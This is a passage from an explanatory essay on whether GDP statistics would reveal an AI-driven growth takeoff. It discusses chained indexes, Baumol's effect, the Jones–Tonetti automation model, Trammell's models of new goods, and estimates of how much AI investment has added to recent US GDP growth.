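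Wentworth argues that real GDP would look smooth even after an enormous jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate it using prices from after the jump. Most of the weight would then go to whatever AI had not made cheaper, even if that were only paintings by the old masters. He therefore thinks smooth GDP is almost no evidence about a takeoff. Some people argue that AI will arrive gradually because GDP grew smoothly through every earlier technological revolution, and Wentworth once found this fairly convincing.

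As stated, this applies to an index with fixed recent prices. Wentworth acknowledges that the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses chaining instead, but he experimented with chaining and judged that the lesson for long-run growth was much the same. Whether he is right matters because nearly all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now chain their figures.

Suppose a good always accounts for 1% of spending while its price falls by a factor of a trillion, its quantity rises by the same factor, and nothing else changes. Total output rises by a factor of ten billion when measured at the original prices, but by only 1% at the final prices. A continuously chained index rises by a factor of (10¹²)^0.01, or about 32%, which over sixty years adds almost half a percentage point to annual growth. Chained GDP therefore reflects the technical change, but far less than the size of that change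 might suggest.

In a chained index, a good loses weight only when its share of spending falls, however cheap it becomes. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of US private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. That decline fits Wentworth's argument, but the share is still far from zero, even though the number of transistors on a chip has risen 50 million-fold since the 1970s.

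Wentworth's prediction of a smooth curve after a jump in AI is therefore too strong for countries that chain their GDP. If people already spend a lot on something and its price collapses, growth will rise while the price is falling, as in the tutoring example. Wentworth partly concedes this, saying that a revolution in one sector can raise chained growth for a few years before the sector loses weight in GDP.

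His argument works better for something that is cheap from the start. One reader of his post imagined a pill that adds thirty years of healthy life. If the pill is expensive at first and slowly becomes affordable, GDP rises a lot. If it costs almost nothing when it first goes on sale, it adds little to GDP and eliminates much of the existing spending on health care, so the economy might appear to shrink. An AI doctor that was free from its first day could have the same effect.

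### What the extra units are worth

Other readers defended the low weight on cheap goods. In 1960, people saved transistors for important work such as running banks and planning the path of a spacecraft. Today people also use them to watch short videos. The first thousand transistors were worth far more than the latest billion, but 1960 prices would value them all equally. One reader gave the example of wine made in 2058, which can't be bought at any price before that year. Its price then falls from infinity to an ordinary level, and nobody would want a growth statistic to count that fall as enormous growth.

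Trammell agrees that going back to old weights is no solution. He imagines a character from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* turning the oceans into orange juice. The oceans hold about 1.3 × 10²¹ litres, so at an old price of $2 a litre, the juice would be worth more than 20 million times the world's annual output. People living near a beach would have free orange juice, but it would be absurd to call this the greatest economic boom in history.

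Wentworth accepted in a later update that GDP at 1960 prices is a poor measure of how much better off people are, but he still thinks it gives a good idea of how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. That strangeness is closer to what people who worry about a takeoff want to know about, though the orange juice example shows that strangeness and economic importance can be very different.

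Both replies are about the value of the last unit bought. Buyers valued the earlier units more, and a chained index captures some of that extra value when the price falls gradually, because it counts each new purchase at about the most the buyer would pay for it. When a price collapses between two measurements, or a product starts out free, statisticians have to guess at that extra value or leave it out.

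Trammell shows that the method would work perfectly if everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending between goods in the same proportions whether they were rich or poor. With continuous data, chained growth in consumption would then match the growth of a consistent measure of how well off people were. In practice, people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. Trammell's models of new goods show how far GDP can diverge from prosperity as a result.

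### Baumol's effect

Growth can also be low because the economy really is producing little more of what people want. Imagine 100 workers, each of whom can produce either one crate of goods or one hour of nursing care per hour. People always want equal numbers of crates and hours of care. Better machines then repeatedly double the number of crates a worker can make in an hour, but an hour of care still takes an hour.

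| Crates per worker per hour | Workers making goods | Workers providing care | Output of each per hour | Growth from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 11% |
| 16 | 6 | 94 | 94 | 6% |

Even if the machines could make crates without any workers, output could at most double, because everyone would then be providing care. If both jobs pay the same wage, the price of care relative to goods doubles with each row, and goods' share of spending falls from 50% to 6%.

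This is Baumol's effect, named after the economist William Baumol, whose best-known example was live music. A string quartet takes as much labour to perform as it did two centuries ago, but the players' wages have to keep up with those in industries where productivity has risen. The products of slowly improving industries therefore become more expensive relative to everything else. If people keep buying them, these industries take a growing share of spending, and growth in the whole economy falls towards their slow rate.

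In every row of the table, crates and care grow by the same percentage. The Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indexes all give that percentage, so changing the weights cannot raise measured growth. In the tutoring example, people had forty times as much tutoring, and the index only determined how much that increase counted toward real GDP growth.

Real economies can have both problems, and the share of spending on the cheap good may fall in either case. Trammell suggests a thought experiment that helps separate them. Suppose most spending eventually went to renting natural beaches and historical artefacts, whose supply is fixed. Banning these rentals would make measured growth explode because only fast-growing goods would be left in the index. But people would be worse off, and a ban on nursing care would not help those who needed a nurse.

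### The Jones–Tonetti model

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the idea of a bottleneck to AI. They treat production as a large set of tasks, each of which firms give to people or to machines, whichever is cheaper. Leaving out some constants, total output *Y* depends on the amount *Y*ᵢ of each task as follows:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like the crates and the care. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. Jones and Tonetti choose values between 0 and 1, so every task can become a bottleneck, which they call a "weak link".

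The formula is simplest at an elasticity of 0.5. Suppose AI can do tasks *A*, which account for 30% of spending, but not tasks *B*, which account for the other 70%. If all quantities start at 1, then

1/*Y* = 0.3/*A* + 0.7/*B*

Doubling *A* raises output to 1 / (0.15 + 0.7) = 1.18. Ten times as much *A* raises it to 1.37. If tasks *A* become free and unlimited, the first term disappears and output is 1 / 0.7 = 1.43, which is the most that progress on *A* alone can produce.

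In general, making tasks with a share *s* of spending free multiplies output by (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | Output at elasticity 0.3 | Output at elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.17 times | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 19 times | 1,000 times |

These limits hold the amount of every other task fixed. If the workers and machines that used to do tasks *A* moved to tasks *B* and were just as productive there, the limit of 1.43 would rise to 1.43², or 2.04. Since people take time to change occupations, the lower limit is a better guide to the first few years.

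Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks to be automated. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) also concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines can do the vast majority of tasks. GDP would therefore show little change while AI took over the first half of the economy.

Jones adds that bottlenecks, which delay the benefits of AI, may also bring its dangers sooner. Damaging one essential part of a system can stop the whole system, and someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. This supports Kokotajlo's view that causing a catastrophe may be easier than accelerating growth.

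The size of the delay depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 and calculated that unlimited productivity at cognitive tasks, which they took to be a third of GDP, would raise output by 50%. By March they had switched to 0.3, and the gain fell below 20%. They base these values on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, most of which estimate between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those estimates as an upper limit because firms can also change which tasks they automate.

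### The simulated growth path

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti estimate how automation worked in the past. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster in the machines' tasks than in the human ones. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, growth in total factor productivity (the output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) would have been at least 87% lower.

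These estimates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti call the use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT's estimate, the lower limit on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

In the model, automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks. The March draft has two main scenarios. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. In the other, the whole economy behaves as the computer industry has.

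| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, initially | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060 if machines can do every task |

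Growth accelerates in both, but bottlenecks slow it down. Whether it eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback from automation to research, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43*x*) / 3%

where *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The 1.43 is 1/(1−σ) at an elasticity of 0.3, and its match with the earlier limit on output is a coincidence. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating without limit. If it is below 1 and some work always remains for people, growth settles at a constant rate. The private business scenario is just under 1 and the computer scenario is about 2.

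The computer scenario begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual trend, so it is better read as an illustration of what faster automation would do than as a forecast. In the private business scenario, Jones and Tonetti also vary how much machines can eventually do. Income explodes in the distant future if machines can do everything, but growth falls back to 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks always need a person. The two growth paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so people living through them could not tell from GDP which future was coming.

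The projections have also changed between drafts. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti projected output 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) used figures from that draft to illustrate the gap between economists' and AI companies' expectations, and attributed most of it to beliefs about bottlenecks. According to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), an essay responding to the work, a later draft lowers the elasticity to 0.2 but projects growth reaching 13% by 2040 in its fastest scenario.

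### If machines can do everything

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It accepts much of the model but forecasts that robots will match people at general physical work by around 2030. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering after that because human labour is no longer the bottleneck.

Trammell imagines *K* robots that can make everything, including more robots. Each produces *A* robots' worth of output a year, so total output is *AK*. If people save a share *s* of it to build new robots, the number of robots and the economy both grow at a rate of *sA*. With *A* equal to 2 and a saving rate of 20%, growth is 40% a year before allowing for wear, and it rises further if the robots improve. Jones and Tonetti reach a similar result in their model, where growth explodes when machines can do every task.

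The dispute is therefore mainly about when, or whether, machines will take over the last human tasks. Jones and Tonetti think people may go on doing some jobs for several decades, such as calming a confused patient with dementia at night or rewiring a renovated building. The essay replies that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these jobs that growth requires. It also points out that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early for recent AI to have had much effect. This is a fair criticism of extending the historical trend, but the essay's own case relies on extending another trend, the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR. These are computer tasks, and the essay assumes that progress in physical work will follow.

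The elasticity could also still matter after 2030, because the essay expects other bottlenecks then, such as energy. The same formula applies to them, so the lower the elasticity, the more an energy shortage would limit output. Trammell lists natural resources, fast transport routes, aspects of government and the human touch among the things that could still be scarce. He thinks machines will probably learn to do everything, but he gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently hold back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold.

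## How new goods can hold down measured growth after full automation

Measured growth could stay modest even if machines did every job and no natural resource ran short. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, expects AI to create new products as well as more of the old ones. He argues that the new products could hold down real GDP growth while making everyone much better off.

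### The case for explosive growth

Trammell starts from the *AK* argument, which he considers powerful. If robots can make everything, including more robots, output grows at the saving rate *s* times *A*, the yearly output of each robot. Allowing for a fraction *d* of the robots that wears out each year, the growth rate is

*g* = *sA* − *d*

If *A* is 2, the saving rate is 20% and capital wears out at 10% a year, growth is 30% a year. A better design that raises *A* to 5 increases growth to 90%. Growth stays constant while technology is unchanged and rises whenever *A* does.

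An economy that depends on human workers cannot grow like this, because extra machines are little use without people to run them. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy uses the same idea to explain the history of world growth. For most of the last 10,000 years, extra output fed a larger population, which produced still more, so growth accelerated. In the late 19th century, people began having fewer children as they grew richer, and extra output no longer increased the supply of labour. If robots could do all work, it would do so again, because output could be used to build more robots.

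Other models lead to the same conclusion. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the literature and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, whereas automating research might not do so by itself. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines cannot do every task at first but take over more as the economy accumulates data and capital. Either one alone produces only finite growth, but together they make output infinite within a finite time. No real economy could achieve this, so the result means only that nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating.

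As a rough guide to how high growth could go, Trammell points out that an octopus population can multiply 250,000-fold in a year if it has enough resources. If robots could do the same and people saved 20% of output, growth would be about 5 million percent a year, more than a million times today's rate. He thinks robots could probably multiply even faster, because specialised factories could divide up the work, while each octopus egg has to develop into a whole octopus by itself.

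Trammell also considers a simpler argument, that if robots did everything people do, but 100 times as fast, they could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten. He sees two gaps in it. Some research may consist of steps that have to happen one after another, and robots might change which products people invent as well as how soon they invent them. His objection to the *AK* argument develops the second possibility.

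### Homothetic preferences

The *AK* argument treats output as a single quantity, measured in robots. Real GDP growth is instead an average over many goods, weighted by spending shares. It reliably tracks how well off people are only if everyone has the same homothetic preferences and those preferences never change.

Preferences are homothetic if anyone who prefers one bundle of goods to another would still prefer it after both bundles had doubled, tripled or grown by any other factor. People with such preferences divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they become, so a billionaire spends as large a share of his budget on bread as a pauper does. Economists can then describe everyone's tastes with a utility function *U* that doubles when every quantity doubles. With *x*ᵢ for the quantity of good *i*, and *U*ᵢ for the extra utility from one more unit of it, growth in real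 consumption is

*g* = Σ *s*ᵢ*g*ᵢ = Σ *U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*g*ᵢ / Σ *U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ = growth rate of *U*

The extra utility from one more unit of a good can replace its price in the middle expression because people adjust their purchases until the two are proportional. The numerator is then the rate at which utility rises. The denominator equals *U* because *U* doubles when all quantities double.

Real preferences are different because people can have enough of something. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined an empire whose only product is horses. Its people would rather have ten horses than five, but no number of horses would make them as well off as a middle-class American today. An index that doubles whenever the number of horses doubles has no such limit, so with enough horses the empire would have a higher real GDP than the United States. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age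 of AI* quotes a similar example from Trammell's work with Charles Jones. Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, died of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today.

This problem differs from the common complaint that GDP leaves out much of the value of free or newly invented products. Statisticians could in principle correct that omission by asking people how much they would have paid for those products. But unless preferences are homothetic, unchanging and the same for everyone, even perfect data would not produce an index that always rises when people become better off.

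### Food and string quartets

In Trammell's simplest model, people at first consume only food, and the quantity of food grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Once quartets are established, the number of performances grows by only 1% a year. People get utility from both, but only up to a limit for each.

For example, suppose *c* units of either good provide *c*/(1 + *c*) of utility, a special case of Trammell's formula. One unit then provides 0.5, and no amount provides more than 1. If people have one unit of each good when quartets become established, the economy develops as follows.

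| Years later | Food | Quartets | Food's share of spending | Real GDP growth | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 3.0% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 45% | 2.8% | 1.28 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 1.6 | 24% | 2.0% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 132 | 2.7 | 4% | 1.1% | 1.72 |
| 200 | 17,293 | 7.3 | below 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.88 |

Food becomes so plentiful that another unit is worth almost nothing, so its share of spending shrinks sharply and growth falls towards 1%, the rate at which quartets grow. Without quartets, growth would have stayed at 5% forever. But utility from food alone could never exceed 1, and people with both goods have reached that level by the first row of the table.

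*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) describes a version in which people also choose how to divide their labour between farming and music. Productivity grows by 5% a year in farming and 1% in music. As before, real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%, and people are better off than they would have been without music.

### How the order of events changes GDP

The same model shows that real GDP depends on an economy's path as well as its endpoint. Suppose that quartets spread quickly at the start, when people have one unit of food. Their arrival would raise real GDP 3.5-fold in a continuously chained index. Over the next century, GDP would grow about sevenfold again, to roughly 26 times its level before quartets. An economy with food alone would have grown 132-fold in that time.

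Suppose that all the quartets stop playing at the end of the century. By then they account for 96% of spending, and losing them cuts real GDP by 99.7%, to about 8% of its level before quartets existed. People are left with 132 times as much food as they started with, and nothing else. If nobody had invented the quartet, they would have the same amount of food, but their measured GDP would be about 1,700 times higher.

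The two changes do not cancel out because the index values them at different times. Quartets arrive while food is scarce and takes up much of people's spending, but they disappear when food is so abundant that people spend almost nothing on it. This could not happen if everyone had the same unchanging, homothetic preferences.

In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell generalised the point by imagining an alternative United States that matched the real one in 1950 and 2025 but got the iPhone in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Unless preferences satisfy all three conditions, real GDP growth over the period could come to any total, depending on how the years in between were reordered. He concluded that real GDP is not a quantity. His interviewer, Anson Ho, thought this was partly a matter of words, because physicists also use quantities that depend on the path taken, such as the work done in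 moving an object.

Path dependence is a bigger problem for comparing GDP across decades than for noticing a sudden acceleration. If real GDP grew 30% in a single year, the quantities of the goods people were spending money on would still have risen by about 30% on average. But an economy could reach ten times today's real GDP at different levels of technology.

### One new good after full automation

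Quartets can slow growth in an economy that never automates anything. Trammell (2025) had earlier applied the idea directly to AI in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*. The example starts with one old good and output growing by 2% a year. Then a technological advance automates all production and makes a new good possible. For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year. People already have enough of the old good, so they put all the additional output into the new one. After 14 years, they consume 66 units of the new good for every unit of the old.

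From then on, productivity in the new good stops growing, while the quantity of the old good grows by 100% a year. Each time that quantity doubles, the value of another unit halves, so the old good's share of spending stays at 1/67. Real GDP therefore grows by 1/67 of 100%, or 1.5% a year, which is slower than before automation. If nobody had invented the new good, growth would have gone from 2% to 30% and then to 100%.

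In this example, statisticians miss no value when the new good appears, because its first price is just high enough that nobody buys it. The takeoff would be hard to miss in real GDP, which grows by 30% a year for 14 years before it slows down. After that, new goods keep real GDP from showing how fast productive capacity grows.

Trammell gives two reasons why new goods might be slow to multiply. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more products, so each may improve more slowly. Producers also often learn by making things, so they may learn slowly while a product is still expensive and they make few units of it. In the interview he added that some advanced products might require many steps in sequence, no matter how many robots were available.

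These reasons are plausible but not decisive, since some new products, such as semiconductors, have multiplied very quickly. Richer countries today usually have higher GDP, and people have usually become better off as GDP has grown over the decades, but Trammell argues that these correlations do not show whether a future with faster growth would be better than one with slower growth and more new goods. If every new good grew more slowly than the ones before it, inventing more of them would always lower GDP growth and make people better off, yet GDP would still be higher in richer countries and would still rise over time.

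### Goods that become unlimited in turn

New goods can keep GDP growth steady even if they grow quickly. In another of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, each on its own date. A good *i* years from that date has a price of *i*, so its price falls to zero as the date approaches. People can get only limited utility from any one good, and they divide a fixed budget among the goods that are not yet free.

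With the utility function and budget that Trammell chooses, people buy only goods that will become unlimited within a year. They buy −ln(*i*) units of each, and each quantity grows at a rate of −1/(*i* ln *i*). The table shows four goods at one moment, with each good's weight in spending relative to an average of 1.

| Years until unlimited | Price | Quantity bought | Weight in spending | Annual growth rate of quantity |
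|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 434% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.18 | 2,171% |

The weight is −4*i* ln(*i*), so weight times growth is always 4. Real GDP growth is the average of this product over all the goods people are buying, so it is 400% a year. A year later, each of these goods is free and newer goods have taken their places. The quantity of every good grows faster and faster until it is unlimited, but GDP growth stays at 400%.

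Trammell compares the goods to books. Anyone can already open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. More generally, people spend little on a new product at first because it is too expensive, then a lot as it becomes affordable, and finally little again because they have enough of it. He cites the economist James Bessen's finding of this rise and fall for several important goods. Trammell tentatively guesses that a similar process helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been nearly constant for so long.

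The 400% figure depends on the pace at which successive goods become unlimited. At a hundredth of that pace, the same calculation would give growth of 4% a year, and if AI doubled the pace, GDP growth would double too. In the model, then, growth in individual goods can explode without showing up in GDP only if new goods keep arriving at the same pace. Robots that did research 100 times as fast might well make new goods arrive faster.

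### Whether this is only Baumol's effect

Several readers challenged Trammell's 2025 post. Jess Riedel argued that the result came almost entirely from the shape of the utility function rather than from automation or new goods. He rebuilt the example with both goods available from the start and productivity growing at a constant rate in each. Growth still fell, because people eventually had enough of the fast-growing good and switched to the slow-growing one, as in the Baumol effect.

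Suppose productivity grows by 5% a year for one good and 1% for the other, and automation triples both rates. Growth would eventually fall to 3%, below the economy's original 5%, but without automation it would have fallen to 1%. Riedel concluded that the past is a reasonable guide to the effect of AI, since people would have no particular reason to switch to a slow-growing good just as automation arrived.

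Trammell was happy to call his result "basically Baumol", but he distinguished it from the usual argument. People who use Baumol's effect to predict modest growth from AI generally point to a product that only humans can make, such as a handicraft. Others reply that no such product is important enough to hold back the whole economy. In Trammell's example, growth slows even though machines make everything.

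He also argued that the timing need not be a coincidence, because the advances that automate existing work might also make new products possible and change which products improve fastest. And people would not have to switch to slow-growing goods immediately. At 30% growth, the economy would soon be far larger than anything in human experience, and the switch could happen at any point along the way.

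Riedel objected that automation normally means producing more of something people could already make in small amounts. If people could make a little of the new good without full automation, the economy would eventually have shifted towards it anyway. The only product Riedel could think of that would require full automation was a human painting of the fully automated economy. Trammell retitled the post to make clear that it was about automation together with new goods, and said he was arguing only that slow growth was possible.

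Riedel's argument is stronger on this point. Growth would be slow only if AI introduced very attractive new goods that were hard to produce in larger quantities, and Trammell gives no direct evidence that this will happen. Riedel also thought that growth would be rapid as long as some people had desires with no obvious limit, such as exploring other galaxies. Still, Trammell's reply weakens any forecast that relies on today's tastes, since nobody knows what people hundreds of times richer would want to buy.

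Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, suggested the outcome depends on whether the new goods need much human labour. New goods in the past often needed it, which helped keep wages rising. If machines make the new goods cheaply, Tadepalli expected productivity in making them to grow and the slowdown not to happen. Trammell answered with the example of goods that become unlimited one after another, in which GDP growth stays steady even though the quantity of every good explodes.

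### How fast Trammell expects growth to be

Trammell does not think new goods are likely to cancel out the effect of automation. In 2025 he said he would be surprised if they did so by themselves, and that they could also speed up growth if they multiplied faster than other goods. In his August 2026 essay he calls the growth rate suggested by the octopus, six or seven orders of magnitude above today's, "a natural central case" for a fully automated world.

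His overall estimate is much lower because of two uncertainties. One is the one-in-three chance he gives to a permanent bottleneck, which would keep growth from rising more than tenfold. In the remaining two-thirds of cases, where machines automate everything, he gives a one in four chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate. The combined probability is

1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

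His median is therefore a peak of about ten times today's growth, or roughly 30% a year for the world economy. He counts a growth rate as the peak only if it lasts while the economy grows at least tenfold. He also gives a one in four chance that, with full automation, growth peaks at more than a trillion times today's rate. Because his range is so wide, the median is more a dividing line between very different futures than a likely outcome.

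Trammell says he is better at generating insights than at weighing them, and these are personal guesses rather than results of his models. He is uncertain partly because he thinks slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation could delay growth for two or three decades, and partly because people know so little about such a rich world. After 25 years of 30% growth, the economy would be about 700 times larger, and he has no idea whether people would then want more of the same goods or greater variety.

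Even his median would clearly show up in GDP statistics, since the world economy has never come close to growing 30% a year. In the interview he said it would be "pretty weird" if new goods kept growth as low as today's indefinitely. But he thought it quite possible that measured growth would stay unimpressive for a while after the world had begun to look remarkably different.

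## Where AI appears in the national accounts today

AI was a small part of the US economy in 2025 and 2026, and it affected measured GDP mainly through the construction of data centres. The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, so economists have to estimate its contribution from wider categories such as software, computers and construction.

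GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. How a payment for AI affects GDP depends on who makes it and why.

### One rack of servers

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, traced these payments in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* and gave typical prices for a modern rack of servers with 72 AI chips. Installing one in a data centre costs about $4.5 million, with about $3 million going to the rack and the rest to the building, power supply, cooling and land. If the rack is imported and American firms supply everything else, investment rises by $4.5 million, imports by $3 million and US GDP by $1.5 million. (The true GDP figure is slightly lower, because buying land does not count as investment.) Statisticians subtract the imports because the investment figure includes equipment made abroad.

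A rack of AI servers may well be an import even if Nvidia, an American company, designed its chips. Asian firms make most of the chips, and many of the servers come from Mexico or Vietnam. The design work is American output, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that some of it may be missing from the accounts if companies do not fully record the income as exports of services.

Once the rack is running, cloud companies rent it out for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. The accounts treat its services differently depending on the kind of user.

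| Use of the rack | Treatment in the US accounts |
|---|---|
| An AI company trains a new model | Investment in research and development |
| Households pay for chatbot subscriptions | Consumption |
| A government department runs its own models | Government consumption |
| A foreign company rents computing power | Exports |
| A US carmaker runs its production line | Intermediate input, with no direct addition to GDP |
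| People use a free chatbot | No sale to record |

Training a model adds to GDP only because statisticians treat research as a lasting asset, and only if the company records the spending as research. The United States began counting software as investment in 1999, and a 2008 revision of the international accounting rules did the same for research and development. Under the older rules, much of today's spending on AI would have been counted as an intermediate input.

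### AI investment before and after imports

According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made capital expenditures of $412 billion in 2025, or 1.31% of US GDP. This figure is a poor guide to AI's contribution to growth because the companies build data centres around the world, and some of the money buys land or has nothing to do with AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, because it also owns many warehouses.

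Investment also adds to growth only when it rises. If the five companies had again spent $412 billion in 2026, at unchanged prices, their spending would have added nothing to that year's growth, even though they would have installed as much new computing power as the year before.

Some of the most striking claims about AI and growth ignore imports. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), adds up the contributions of software, computers, data centres and power facilities, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. The table uses the data published with the note and gives contributions to annualized GDP growth in percentage points.

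| Quarter | Software | Computers | Data centres and power | Total before imports | Net imports of computers | Total after imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.99 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2025 Q2 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 2025 Q3 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.43 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2026 Q1 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

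On average, these categories added 0.8 percentage points to growth in 2025 before subtracting imports and about 0.5 points after. In the first quarter of 2026, they contributed about a third of the economy's 2.1% growth. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) cites an estimate by Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023.

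Other estimates are lower. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that technology investment, net of imports, contributed almost 0.3 points in the first quarter of 2025, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. TD Securities, quoted in FXStreet's *US GDP*, concluded that AI contributed essentially nothing to growth over the whole of 2025, because imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted 1.3 points in the last quarter.

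The disagreement is mainly about which goods to include. Soto and colleagues count all software and computers, including ordinary office machines, but leave out networking equipment because the official category also includes mobile phones. They also have to guess how much of the imported equipment went into investment rather than consumption. Even their highest quarterly figure, before subtracting imports, is little more than one percentage point. Adding that to the usual US growth rate would not bring it to the 5% a year at which Davidson starts measuring a takeoff.

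These calculations do not show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Builders who work on data centres might otherwise have built houses, and residential investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes the fall partly to competition from data centres. But rising share prices may have encouraged people to spend more, and these estimates leave out that possible effect of AI.

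The boom has been uneven in 2026. In the second quarter, AI-related imports levelled off and investment grew more slowly, according to Econbrowser's *AI Related Imports Flattens Out, Investment Decelerates* (2026). In the third quarter, the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, the fastest in a year. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported that investment in information processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%. But Rainey notes that imports of computer chips and other AI-related goods also surged.

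Computer prices also rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after falling for decades, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026). When prices rise, the same spending buys less real investment.

### AI that businesses buy

When a business buys AI to help make what it sells, the AI can do much of the work without changing GDP. Suppose a law firm sells $1,000 of contracts and buys nothing from other companies. It then starts paying an AI company $100 to draft them. The AI company now contributes $100 to GDP and the law firm contributes $900, so the total is still $1,000. GDP rises only if the lawyers use the time they save to produce more or better work.

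Nobody knows how much AI output goes to businesses as an intermediate input. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share currently goes to final users, including AI companies that train models, and estimate that a fully used server rack pays for itself in about a year. They therefore expect the services of new data centres to add about as much to GDP as their construction did. The payback estimate relies on quoted rental prices, but large customers often negotiate their own contracts. If businesses use most of the output as an intermediate input, much less of it will directly increase GDP.

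Cheap AI could reduce nominal GDP. Suppose competition forces a law firm to cut its price for the same contracts from $1,000 to $600. If statisticians notice the price cut, they record unchanged real output. If they miss it, they wrongly record a 40% fall in output. Soto and colleagues warn that falling prices can distort measured output in this way because statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue.

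Total nominal GDP does not have to fall, because the clients now have $400 to spend on something else. It would fall if they saved the money and nobody else borrowed and spent it, though the central bank could then try to increase spending by cutting interest rates. So lower revenue in the industries that use AI does not by itself show that nominal GDP will shrink.

Highfill and Samuels explain that many of these measurement errors become part of measured total factor productivity. This happens when statisticians do not observe an AI service that a company gets free or bundled with other software, or do not know its quality-adjusted price. In Highfill and Samuels' main analysis, productivity grew faster after 2021 in the industries that used AI most. The result was weaker when they assumed AI had become widespread at a different date, so it is only tentative evidence that businesses' use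 of AI has begun to affect the accounts.

### Free chatbots

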